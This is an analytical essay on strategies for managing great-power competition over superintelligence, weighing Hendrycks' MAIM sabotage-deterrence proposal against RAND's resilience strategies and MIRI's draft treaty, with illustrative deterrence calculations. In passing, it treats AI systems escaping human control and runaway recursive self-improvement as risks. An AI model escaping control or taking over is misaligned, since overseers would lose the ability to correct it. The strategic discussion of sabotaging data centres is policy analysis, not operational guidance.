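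The parallel with limits on missile defence is imperfect. Those limits protected each side's ability to hit back after an attack, whereas limits on fortifying data centres would protect each side's ability to attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that the bidder has already done something intolerable by then, but the vulnerability they want to preserve is still to a first attack rather than to retaliation.

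The ban on fortification is also hard to reconcile with their wish to keep AI away from terrorists, since they recommend guarding model weights like classified intelligence to do so. Companies would have to be secure enough to stop criminals but open enough for Chinese or American spies to get in. Hendrycks accepts this, and told Frazier and colleagues that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years, make American companies less competitive and probably reduce stability.

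### Is MAIM a description or a proposal?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim both that states are already in a MAIM regime and that they should preserve and improve it. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell which claim the paper was making. In a comment on their article, a defender of the paper admitted that the paper could have been clearer.

The paper varies in how strongly it claims that MAIM already exists. The abstract says MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, while other passages use the weaker phrases "already approaching" and "may soon exist". Two weeks after publication, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing "where the world might be at later", and that he did not think the idea had been on China's radar.

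The softer version is easier to defend. Mowshowitz points out that this kind of deterrence needs common knowledge. Each government must believe that superintelligence is coming, that at least one rival believes it too, and that the rival would attack and either succeed or start a total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it, even though a bomb is much easier to recognise than a superintelligence.

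Delaney breaks the descriptive claim into three steps and gives each a probability. He puts the chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States builds superintelligence alone at about 70 percent. If China expects this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it attacks American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these personal judgements gives a probability of about 25 percent that the whole sequence happens at some point, which is a far weaker claim than that it governs behaviour now.

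More recent evidence is mixed. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. This shows that senior officials now treat American AI as a security threat, but not that they fear permanent domination. A month later, Rendall and colleagues wrote that they did not think China was yet bent on racing to superintelligence. They found it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless, but thought war more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. MAIM seems best understood as a forecast of how states would behave once their leaders took superintelligence seriously.

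The normative claim could be right even if that forecast is wrong, but governments would then have to create the regime rather than just preserve it. To judge the claim, Delaney compares three outcomes: MAIM leads to nuclear war, MAIM brings about a negotiated joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. The choice depends on how bad nuclear war would be, how much the extra time would improve the chance of solving alignment (making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend), and how much worse it would be to share the future with China than to have the United States dominate it.

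Much depends on the second of these, as an example with invented numbers shows. An American official values a future led by the United States at 1, a future shared with China at 0.7, and both nuclear war and loss of control at 0. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance of solving alignment from 0.4 to 0.8, the slowdown is worth 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7) and racing is worth 0.4. MAIM is then the better choice as long as the chance that it ends in nuclear war is below about 29 percent. But if the slowdown would raise the chance of solving alignment only from 0.6 to 0.7, the slowdown is worth 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) and racing is worth 0.6, so the official should prefer to race even if MAIM carried no risk of war.

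### Seven differences from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM suggests a comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD). Wildeford and Delaney identify seven conditions that make MAD work, and they think MAIM clearly lacks four and may lack the other three.

| What makes MAD work | The position under MAIM | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | AI advances gradually, with no obvious point at which to respond | Lacking |
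| States can see an attack coming | States may hide AI projects, and outsiders may misjudge how capable they are | Lacking |
| The victim knows who attacked | Attackers can disguise attacks that use AI | Lacking |
| The victim can still retaliate after a first strike | Nobody knows what an advanced AI attack would leave intact | Uncertain |
| Retaliation is almost sure to succeed | Sabotage may fail, or the victim may rebuild | Uncertain |
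| States are unlikely to lose control of the weapons | AI systems may escape human control | Uncertain |
| Both sides understand all this | Few governments yet think in these terms | Lacking |

Hendrycks never meant the comparison to be exact, and told Frazier and colleagues that he used the acronym largely to allude to MAD. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney also thought they had partly misread the proposal. Their doubts about attribution and retaliation suggest that one country's AI would attack another country and the victim's AI would strike back, whereas MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, which states could carry out with ordinary spies, hackers and missiles. But the defender agreed that limited visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than MAD.

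### Preemption without retaliation

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja gave a fuller answer, arguing that critics have judged MAIM by the standards of a different kind of deterrence. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas they describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A rival disables the project when it sees an imminent threat, so it doesn't need a force that can survive an attack and retaliate. The bidder also doesn't need to know who would sabotage the project, because expecting that somebody will gives it a reason not to start.

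This reply deals with two of the seven conditions, attribution and the survival of a retaliatory force. Once the aim is to stop the project, the danger of losing control of AI also becomes a reason for sabotage. But deterrence still requires a rival to recognise a dangerous project, see it in time and disable it, and the bidder to expect the rival to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that red lines need not be precise and that openness between states would improve visibility. They also point out that MAD has survived even though reality has often strained its assumptions.

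The reply makes the reliability of sabotage more important than before. If no punishment follows, the bidder risks only what it loses when the project fails. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the bidder. Let p be the chance that sabotage stops the bid, and K what a failed bid costs compared with never having tried. Bidding pays when

(1 − p) × 100 > p × K

If a successful bid is worth 100 units to the bidder and sabotage works nine times in ten, the bidder must stand to lose more than about 11 units from a failed bid to be deterred. If sabotage works only half the time, that loss must exceed 100 units, the amount the bidder would gain by winning.

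Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that K is close to zero, because a state that halts its programme loses about as much as a state whose programme is destroyed. That seems too strong, because a state that gives up only recursion can keep its data centres and use them for everything else, while a sabotaged state may lose them. But the measures that would keep an attack limited, such as precise targeting and remote sites, also reduce this loss, so a government risks less by pursuing the forbidden project.

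Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would leave less for research, and by persisting it would show others how dangerous its intentions were. They do not believe a state would press on whatever the consequences. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a bid, though on this argument the threat alone might not prevent one.

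### What is mutual about it

Under MAD, fear of retaliation restrains both sides. MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja restate it, lacks this symmetry. The threat of Chinese sabotage may deter the United States from bidding for superiority, but it does not stop China from sabotaging too early or too often. If anything restrains China, it is fear of American retaliation. MAIM therefore still needs retaliation to restrain the saboteur, and it needs attribution because a victim can punish only an attacker it can identify.

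Attribution also matters for sending warnings. A covert attack that passes for an equipment fault may delay a project, but the bidder cannot learn from it that it has gone further than a rival will tolerate, or which rival objects. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence does not require attribution, yet they also want early attacks to serve as messages. These positions are compatible only if the attacker identifies itself, which exposes it to retaliation.

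Their Iranian example is also one-sided, because the United States could attack Iran's nuclear programme but Iran could not do the same to America's arsenal. In AI, the imbalance runs the other way for Russia, which has no leading project for others to disable. Delaney thinks this may give Russia more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete. The original paper does little to resolve the imbalance. Its conclusion refers to a "retaliatory response" to a bid, which is hard to reconcile with the later insistence that MAIM involves no retaliation.

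The word "mutual" still fits in a more limited sense. The United States and China both have large, exposed AI projects, so each could disable the other's. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, interprets the proposal as one of mutual restraint, in which a state limits its own AI development and threatens sabotage to make rivals do the same. Delaney thinks China might well accept such terms, since a government frightened enough to attack would probably agree to slow its own work in return, and sabotaging American projects while racing ahead with its own would invite escalation. But the ability to attack each other's projects does not by itself produce this restraint, which the two governments would have to negotiate and verify.

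### Whether the regime would be stable

Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM's stability mainly by arguing that rivals will fear a bid for superintelligence, misread each other and be tempted to strike whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. They want to turn this unplanned danger into something more orderly, and hope only that it will hold "for some years", until states can move to a regime they can verify. They see sabotage as a route to cooperation, because governments will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason.

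The earlier example of the closing window supports the case for deterrence on one point. As long as the project stayed vulnerable to sabotage, the rival did better to wait and learn whether the bid was on course to succeed. A believable promise not to fortify the project therefore gives a nervous rival a reason to wait, and many bids that look alarming will fail in the meantime.

Other measures could encourage sabotage. Remote sites and an agreed escalation ladder would make an attack less dangerous for the attacker as well as for the victim's civilians. In the earlier example, a rival that gave the bid only a 0.3 chance of success stood to gain 0.12 from sabotage, but held off because it would lose 0.2 by attacking. If these measures halved that loss to 0.1, the rival would attack a project that would probably have failed anyway. Each attack would be less likely to start a war, but there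 might be many more of them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that rivals would launch some of them after mistaking normal activity for a threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that such errors come from the race, not from MAIM. They are right that poor intelligence would be dangerous in any case. But they also want states to prepare for sabotage, announce their readiness and come to regard it as more acceptable, which would add to the danger. MAIM also offers less stability than MAD, because a single nuclear attack would mean that MAD had failed, whereas MAIM could be working as intended while states regularly damaged each other's computers.

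### Whether the bid is the aggression

Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and that a rival threatening its project is defending itself and the balance of power. They expect opinion to shift in their favor as governments understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

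The argument is most persuasive when a government declares its bid. A state considering a preventive attack usually has to guess what its rival will do with its future strength, but a rival that announces it wants lasting dominance removes much of the doubt. The risk of losing control of the AI adds to the case, since the bidder would be exposing other countries to a danger they had not accepted. The argument is much weaker against a private company whose research gradually becomes more automated without any government announcing a bid.

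Calling sabotage "preemption" also makes the case for it seem stronger, since preemption has a better claim to be lawful than prevention. But preemption responds to an imminent attack, and an unfinished superintelligence is not one. Hendrycks and Khoja call it an imminent threat because a recursion could leave no later chance to respond. That is a serious reason to act early, but states have long given the same reason for preventive war.

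The bidder probably wouldn't agree that it was the aggressor, either. Amodei and Aschenbrenner want a lead to protect democracies from a Chinese one, so by their reasoning the aggressor would be whoever attacked an American project. China could say the same of an attack on its own project. A victim that believes it was acting in self-defence will treat the sabotage as the first attack and decide how to retaliate on that basis.

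## The case for restraint and resilience instead of threats

Several researchers at RAND agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that the race towards superintelligence could start a war, but they think threatening sabotage would make war more likely. They would rather make AI projects so hard to attack that nobody gains by trying. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr gave the first version of this argument in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a commentary from March 2025, the same month *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared.

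### A hair-trigger balance

Their main criticism is that under MAIM each side would be ready to start a war over signs that nobody can interpret with confidence. AI development has no obvious threshold at which to attack, so each government would watch the other's work with an intensity "verging on paranoia". The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr repeats in the early 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

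Under MAIM, the pressure to strike early comes from the fear of acting too late. Rehman and his colleagues point out that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack. The rival may therefore lose its chance if it waits for clear evidence, but if it acts on early evidence, it may attack a project that was never a threat. This differs from the hair trigger in nuclear strategy, where each side prepares to fire its weapons immediately because it fears losing them in a first strike. A state whose data centre was wrecked would still have its missiles and its hackers.

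The commentary also argues that the threat is not believable, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The threat could still cause instability if a government tried a smaller attack, which could damage part of its rival's AI industry and might start a war without stopping the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. This reply has some force against the 2025 commentary, which was mostly criticism, but in 2026 Mazarr and Mueller each helped set out an alternative.

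### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr calls his proposal Resilient Equilibrium and presents it as tentative. It has four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- **Intelligence.** The United States would learn as much as it could about foreign AI programmes. It would also watch for misuse and loss of control, and improve its ability to identify attackers.
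- **Investment.** It would keep developing and applying AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
- **Resilience.** It would hide, disperse, defend and duplicate parts of its AI infrastructure. It would also prepare the rest of society for AI-driven harm, through better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice at running essential services when systems fail.

The pledges are the weakest of these, because a promise not to attack has the same commitment problem as a promise not to dominate. If Chinese leaders believed they were about to lose for good, a pledge made in a calmer year would not stop them from attacking. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to work alone, and he treats them as a base for other measures. Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that foreign governments notice whatever fits their existing suspicions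 and believe a state's actions over its words when the two conflict. Racing hard therefore makes it difficult to reassure rivals, but restraint may not earn much trust either.

Staying level matters more. Delaney observes that the gap in capabilities is decisive, and that there is no threshold a country can win by crossing a week early with superintelligence. China is unlikely to lose its standing as a great power if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's. In the decision rule, staying level lowers q, the chance that a bid for superiority succeeds. But a government spending heavily to avoid falling behind looks much like one spending heavily to pull ahead. Mazarr's budget for AI might not differ greatly from Aschenbrenner's, so a rival would have to judge the purpose from other evidence.

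Mazarr puts resilience at the centre of his strategy, where MAIM puts sabotage. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace held because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, and he thinks a regime that depends on readiness to strike first gives up this source of stability. He wants a state to be able to keep working after an attack and retaliate with a wide range of tools. His strategy therefore still contains a threat, but only against a state that attacks.

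### What happens if progress is not gradual

Resilient Equilibrium depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and arrive in some fields long before others. He thinks biology, scientific discovery in general and strategic decision-making are too complex for great intelligence to produce equally great results. Where AI does help, people must still validate the discoveries and manufacture the products, which can take years. He also expects developers to need new methods beyond today's language models, which would make progress even more uneven. If he is right, no country would reach a point where it could impose its will on everyone.

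If he is right, the main danger is a growing number of separate threats, such as a home-made pathogen, a cyberattack on the power grid or an AI system that causes unintended harm. Rival powers would do little about most of these by attacking each other's data centres. In a similar forecast in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the leading powers to reach major milestones at nearly the same time. They think uncertainty about the size and duration of any lead would discourage drastic action.

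Powell's condition from the first section shows why the pace matters. With a fifth of the stakes lost in a war, the threshold was a jump of 25 percentage points in a rival's chance of victory. Suppose AI will eventually add 40 points to that chance. The condition holds if the gain comes all at once, but never if it comes in eight steps of 5 points.

Gradual progress offers less protection against sabotage that causes small losses. If an attack would destroy only 2 percent of what is at stake, the threshold falls to about 2 points, and each 5-point step exceeds it. Powell's model is about wars that settle a dispute, so it fits sabotage only loosely, and wrecking one step may achieve little when many others lead to the same result. Still, slow progress is a better argument against a missile strike than against a covert operation that carries almost no losses for the attacker.

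Events in 2026 support part of the forecast and cast doubt on another part. Mazarr expected alarming incidents to begin, possibly within months, and the swarm of AI agents that worried Amodei is a kind of incident Mazarr described. But Amodei also reported faster progress in the same essay, and it came mainly from AI systems helping to build their successors. This falls short of a full intelligence recursion, but the same process could turn many small steps into a large jump.

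Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change everything, and that leaders who merely believed in one might act dangerously. When he wrote, he saw little sign that leaders believed this. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports described Chinese experts as seeing a gradual contest in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model.

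If a recursion did begin, better intelligence would become more valuable, while the pledges would come under the most strain just when the two countries needed them. The second country could stay level only if it could start its own recursion almost at once. Hardening would still protect the leader's data centres, but it would now also protect the process its rival feared, which the rival could stop only by sabotage.

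Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises RAND's later "Freedom of Action" strategy of September 2026, which advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open. The strategy lists five main uncertainties, including whether a single actor can build a decisive lead. Going it alone may be sensible if such a lead is possible and the United States judges that it could stay dominant. Mazarr's argument depends on the assumption that such a lead probably isn't possible.

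### Riding out the transition

A strategy that worked under either forecast would be more useful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose roughly this in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many long-term options as possible.

Their target is the belief that the first state to build AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous assessment of their paper, lists five assumptions behind an all-out American race:

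- the United States will get to AGI first
- the advantages will come quickly
- rivals will not attack to prevent them
- the lead will last
- the disruption to society will be manageable

Each assumption may be plausible, but the race is worthwhile only if all five are true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be only about a third. Some of them are probably correlated, so the actual chance could be higher, but the plan would still be fragile.

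Under AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient by hardening, dispersing and duplicating facilities and by protecting the people who work in them. It would also develop ways to counter the military capabilities that adversaries build with AI, rather than disabling their projects before they could produce a dangerous weapon, as MAIM would. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report*, Frelinger and Mueller propose a national intelligence centre for AI and a new agency to develop countermeasures quickly.

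Fearon describes possible countermeasures in his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, although he was making a different argument. If AI made submarines easier to find at sea, a country could deploy decoys, or move missile submarines into deep inland waters such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. If AI threatened the communications that control nuclear weapons, the armed forces could combine strong encryption with random codes printed on paper. Such measures lower L, a state's loss if its rival takes the lead. They take time, and Fearon says their speed and effectiveness would depend on politics and organisation.

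Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy is not meant to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. Protection and countermeasures help a country whether it comes first or second, so the United States need not rely on winning to be safe. The strategy also doesn't require China's agreement, as a joint slowdown would. Another RAND paper, from July 2026, argues that even modest advantages in resilience could let a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead in the longer competition afterwards.

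*Analytical Evaluation Report* objects that recursive self-improvement might move too fast for a country to adapt, so that surviving the transition would only delay its strategic irrelevance. This is the most serious problem with the strategy. A countermeasure that takes two years to build is little use if the rival's AI designs a new weapon every month. The strategy would then depend on the United States having comparable AI to design its defences, which brings back some of the pressure to race.

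According to the same assessment, the strategy contradicts itself in how it uses intelligence. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they would rely on a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous military uses of AI in time. The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because a mistake would do much less harm under Rideout. A government that wrongly expected a new weapon would waste money on a defence it didn't need, whereas under MAIM it would attack a nuclear power.

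A further limitation is that American countermeasures lower America's loss from a Chinese lead but do not directly reduce China's fear of an American lead. That fear falls only if China can protect itself too. Rideout would be most stabilising if both countries adopted it, and it could work poorly if only the leader did.

### Whether protection calms a rival or alarms it

The sharpest disagreement between RAND and the authors of MAIM concerns what happens when a state fortifies its data centres. Suppose the United States keeps most of its best AI chips at three enormous sites. It announces that over the next two years it will spread them across a dozen smaller ones, with reinforced buildings, separate power supplies and air defences. (How much this would cost, and how well it would work, is a matter for a later section.)

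Mueller and Mazarr would say that a country makes an attack less tempting by spreading its AI chips across many protected sites. If three sites hold most of the chips, a frightened rival might think that one operation could solve its problem. With a dozen protected sites, no single attack would achieve much. Secure second-strike forces removed a similar temptation in the Cold War. Mueller notes that most measures to protect AI, unlike the tools of conventional war, give a country little extra power to attack others.

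Illustrative numbers for the decision rule show when this reading is right. Suppose China expects gradual progress, and so puts its loss from an American lead at only 0.3, and gives the bid a 0.6 chance of success. A missile strike with an even chance of working would bring a benefit of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09, well below the 0.2 China would lose by launching it. A covert operation with a one-in-five chance of working would bring only 0.036, but that is still worthwhile if China would lose 0.02 by attempting it. If dispersal cuts the operation's chance of success to one in twenty, the benefit falls to 0.009, too little to justify it. The construction work gives China no new reason for a missile strike and, once complete, removes the reason for small attacks, though China might hurry to carry them out before then.

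Hendrycks and Khoja would judge a fortified data centre by what it is running. It might be running the recursion that ends the balance of power, in which case the fortifications protect the bid itself. A missile submarine, by contrast, protects a country's ability to retaliate and does not become more powerful by surviving. They argue that if a state hardens its project while refusing demands for transparency and negotiation, and ignores milder acts of sabotage, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions and could justifiably consider more serious steps. On this view, the two years of construction are dangerous because they give China a deadline to act. *Analytical Evaluation Report* raises the same worry about Rideout, suggesting that Beijing might see protection as preparation for a technological monopoly.

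Each side's Cold War analogy fits a different situation. If the two countries have similar AI and both protect it, neither can gain by attacking and neither is about to dominate, which is close to the stability that RAND wants. If one country is far ahead and only that country is well protected, the other can no longer stop the leader and has no comparable AI of its own. Mueller recognises that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure," but he doubts that vulnerability would be easy to arrange, since the American AI industry has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies.

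### Telling defence from a bid

China would have to judge whether the country building the data centres was bidding for AI superiority. The announcement that it will disperse them is evidence of a bid only to the extent that a country making a bid is more likely to disperse its data centres than one that isn't.

Suppose Chinese analysts put the chance of an American bid at 30 percent before the United States announces that it will disperse its data centres. They think a bid would succeed nine times in ten, and that a country making one would have a 90 percent chance of dispersing its data centres. If they think only 20 percent of countries not making a bid would do the same, the announcement raises their estimate of the chance of a bid to about 66 percent. If they think 60 percent would, their estimate rises only to about 39 percent.

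The difference could decide whether China attacks. In the more frightening case, China's loss from American dominance is 0.8, a strike has an even chance of working, and China loses 0.2 by striking. At 66 percent, the expected benefit of a strike is about 0.24, which exceeds that loss and gives China reason to attack before the work is finished, but at 39 percent the benefit falls to about 0.14 and China holds off.

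Protection is therefore least alarming when many countries and companies do it for ordinary reasons. A government that began before anyone was close to recursive self-improvement would reveal less about its intentions than one that began in the middle of a race. Protection would also be less alarming if it covered hospitals, power grids and ordinary cloud services as well as the most advanced AI, as it would under Mazarr's programme for society as a whole. A country that fortified only its largest training centres, just after declaring that it meant to dominate, would look as if it were bidding for superiority.

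Openness would help more. Mazarr wants to reassure China through transparency, but his protective measures include concealing parts of the AI system, which works against that aim. Concealment, reinforced walls and spare power supplies all make an attack less likely to succeed, but only concealment keeps others from knowing what a site is for. A government that wanted to look defensive could therefore disclose the locations of its dispersed sites and rely on their strength and number to protect them, although Mueller warns that transparency also tends to help an attacker.

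A data centre's location does not reveal what it is computing. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military uses look almost identical and inspectors could tell them apart only by exposing commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. That might show that a protected site served banks rather than missiles. But a recursion is research, so it could take place on civilian machines before anyone had built a weapon.

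The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would come closer to giving China the information it needs. A fortified data centre could be much less frightening if an inspector reported that it was not running a recursion. The two camps could agree on this, because Hendrycks and Khoja object only to hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, not to all protection. They would still disagree about what should happen if the inspector found a recursion. Under MAIM the rival could disable the site, whereas a rival facing well-protected sites would have no easy way to act on the inspector's report.

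AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, takes the opposite approach to RAND. In it, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can destroy the other's AI hardware. They accept this vulnerability alongside an agreement about what the computers may be used for. Without such an agreement, a country that left its data centres exposed would depend entirely on its rival's judgement of how they were being used.

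## The case for agreed limits backed by force

Some people accept that governments may have to destroy a data centre to prevent superintelligence, but want them to agree beforehand on what would justify it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *TIME* magazine in 2023 that countries should sign a moratorium on advanced AI and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky's airstrike would enforce an agreement that the attackers had signed, whereas under MAIM each rival judges for itself when a project has gone too far.

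### Where MAIM falls short as deterrence

David Abecassis of MIRI tested MAIM against deterrence theory in *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay that gives his own views rather than the institute's. He lists seven conditions for success. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The rivals also need the means to carry out their threat and the will to do it. Finally, the state they hope to deter must respond to incentives and expect to lose more than it would gain by crossing the line.

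Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's weakest part. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at an intelligence recursion, which Abecassis considers about the last point at which anyone could react. He also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. In war games he describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI work, and both sides carried on at a slower pace. He had not yet seen even missile strikes stop AI development in a game, though he admits the sample is small.

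The threat of a delay is a weak deterrent when the prize is world dominance. A rival might also have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which would make war more likely. Abecassis is less sure about the last condition. Cautious leaders might hold back for fear of losing a huge investment, while frightened ones might gamble.

He proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily and would have a better chance of stopping them. But such a regime would prevent advanced AI development altogether, so the world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits. He also suggests offering states a share of those benefits. He does not say that any of this requires a treaty, but few governments would give up large data centres just because a rival told them to.

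### Sabotage as the default

A month later, two of his colleagues, Barnett and Scher (2025), listed sabotage as one of four possible responses to advanced AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They rated the risks of each response as follows, where "lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
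|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: states build the means to stop AI development together, then use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project: the United States races for control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: private companies carry on with little government interference | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: states hold AI back by threatening each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

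Barnett and Scher think Threat of Sabotage "may be a default" because it requires no cooperation. If sabotage is easy enough, a government that fears a rival's AI can interfere with it. They are far from certain that this would happen or that it would last.

A negotiated halt would keep AI weak through rules that states had accepted and could check, and would last until researchers had good reason to think progress was safe. Threats of sabotage offer less protection against accidents. Even if the United States and China convinced each other that neither sought dominance, both might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

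Whether threats could keep the peace depends largely on breakout time, which is how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. The regime is stable only if

time to detect + time to disable < breakout time

Suppose a rival needs four months to notice a forbidden project and two more to disable it. If breakout takes five months, the rival is too late. Inspections might cut detection to one month, which would give the rival enough time to act. The two countries could also lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres or chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

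Barnett and Scher observe that, with both changes, the regime would look a lot like their Off Switch. They also think early agreements against secrecy may be critical even to a regime based on threats, and suggest banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines. They propose research into a "palatable and viable version" of rivals putting bombs under each other's data centres.

### What would trigger enforcement, and who would decide

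*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a proposed treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of such an agreement.

The draft limits the amount of computation used to train an AI. Members would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The limits are strict enough to rule out training runs that have already happened, such as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which took about four times the permitted maximum.

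The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, because such research undermines limits on computation. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years, developers could do with 10²² operations what takes 10²⁴ today, and inspectors would not be monitoring training runs that small.

Enforcement begins if export controls and similar measures fail to stop the technology from spreading, or if members find a rogue actor working towards superintelligence. Members would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these failed, they could escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work, against countries outside the treaty as well as members that violate it.

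An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues choose these two countries because they lead in AI, and want few decision-makers so that the council can adapt quickly. The council could act forcefully against a third country, which might see little difference between the treaty and a threat from two superpowers. It would work less well if the United States or China cheated, since its members would then be the accuser and the accused. The accuser might have to act alone, as it would under MAIM, although it could cite inspectors' evidence and a broken promise.

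The draft also depends on timing, because it is meant to stop training before AI can do much of the work of AI research. Once such AI exists, governments must also control how people use it, which requires more intrusive inspection. In September 2026, Amodei reported that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which suggests that this point is close or has passed. If it has, states might have to delete their best systems and go back to weaker ones, which Barnett and Scher expect would be difficult to verify. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist.

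### Why restraint could be in each state's interest

Even a government that cares only about its own country might want an enforceable limit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue this in *Against racing to AGI* by revising the payoffs that supporters of racing assume. In the usual account, the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries would do better if neither raced, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

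The two philosophers change three of the payoffs. They make a mutual race worse, because it raises the risk of several catastrophes, including loss of control and preventive war. They reduce the value of racing alone, because the leader may not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. They also increase the value of mutual restraint, because the two countries could work together on safety. Each country now gets 5 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The philosophers care more about the order of these payoffs than the exact numbers, but the numbers help show what enforcement adds.

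Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. A country that also holds back can expect 5p, and one that races can expect 3p + (1 − p), so restraint is better if p is more than one third. Now suppose a country that held back could catch a racing rival and stop it in time, so that it ended up with 1 rather than 0. Restraint would then be worth 5p + (1 − p), which is better than racing whenever p is above zero, so the country would need almost no trust in its rival.

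Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are confident about cooperation but undecided about deterrence. They think the two might complement each other, since threats could give governments time and cooperation would help them use it better. But they expect the leading AI projects to become much harder to sabotage, partly because AI systems could find and fix security flaws. If spies and hackers could no longer get in, deterrence "would depend solely on threatening ballistic attacks". A government might then consider firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there.

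This warning applies to treaties too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that limited, agreed enforcement, such as severe economic sanctions, is unlikely to lead to military escalation. That seems right for sanctions, but a state might endure them if it expected that soon no one could punish it. If cyberattacks no longer worked, the next step could again be a missile strike. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would already have access to the declared data centres, which should make those easier to shut down without an attack. If a data centre were hidden, other states would still have to choose between accepting the violation and bombing the site.

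### Whether threats must come before inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line it can't monitor, and it could monitor the line only if the threat worked. The one solution he sees is to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but he thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

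A government cannot see what a distant data centre is computing, so it may find it easier to enforce a limit by threatening force if a rival refuses inspections, rather than if the rival begins recursive AI self-improvement. A refusal would be visible, which would make the threat clear enough to work, but the government might then attack a country that had refused only to protect its commercial or military secrets.

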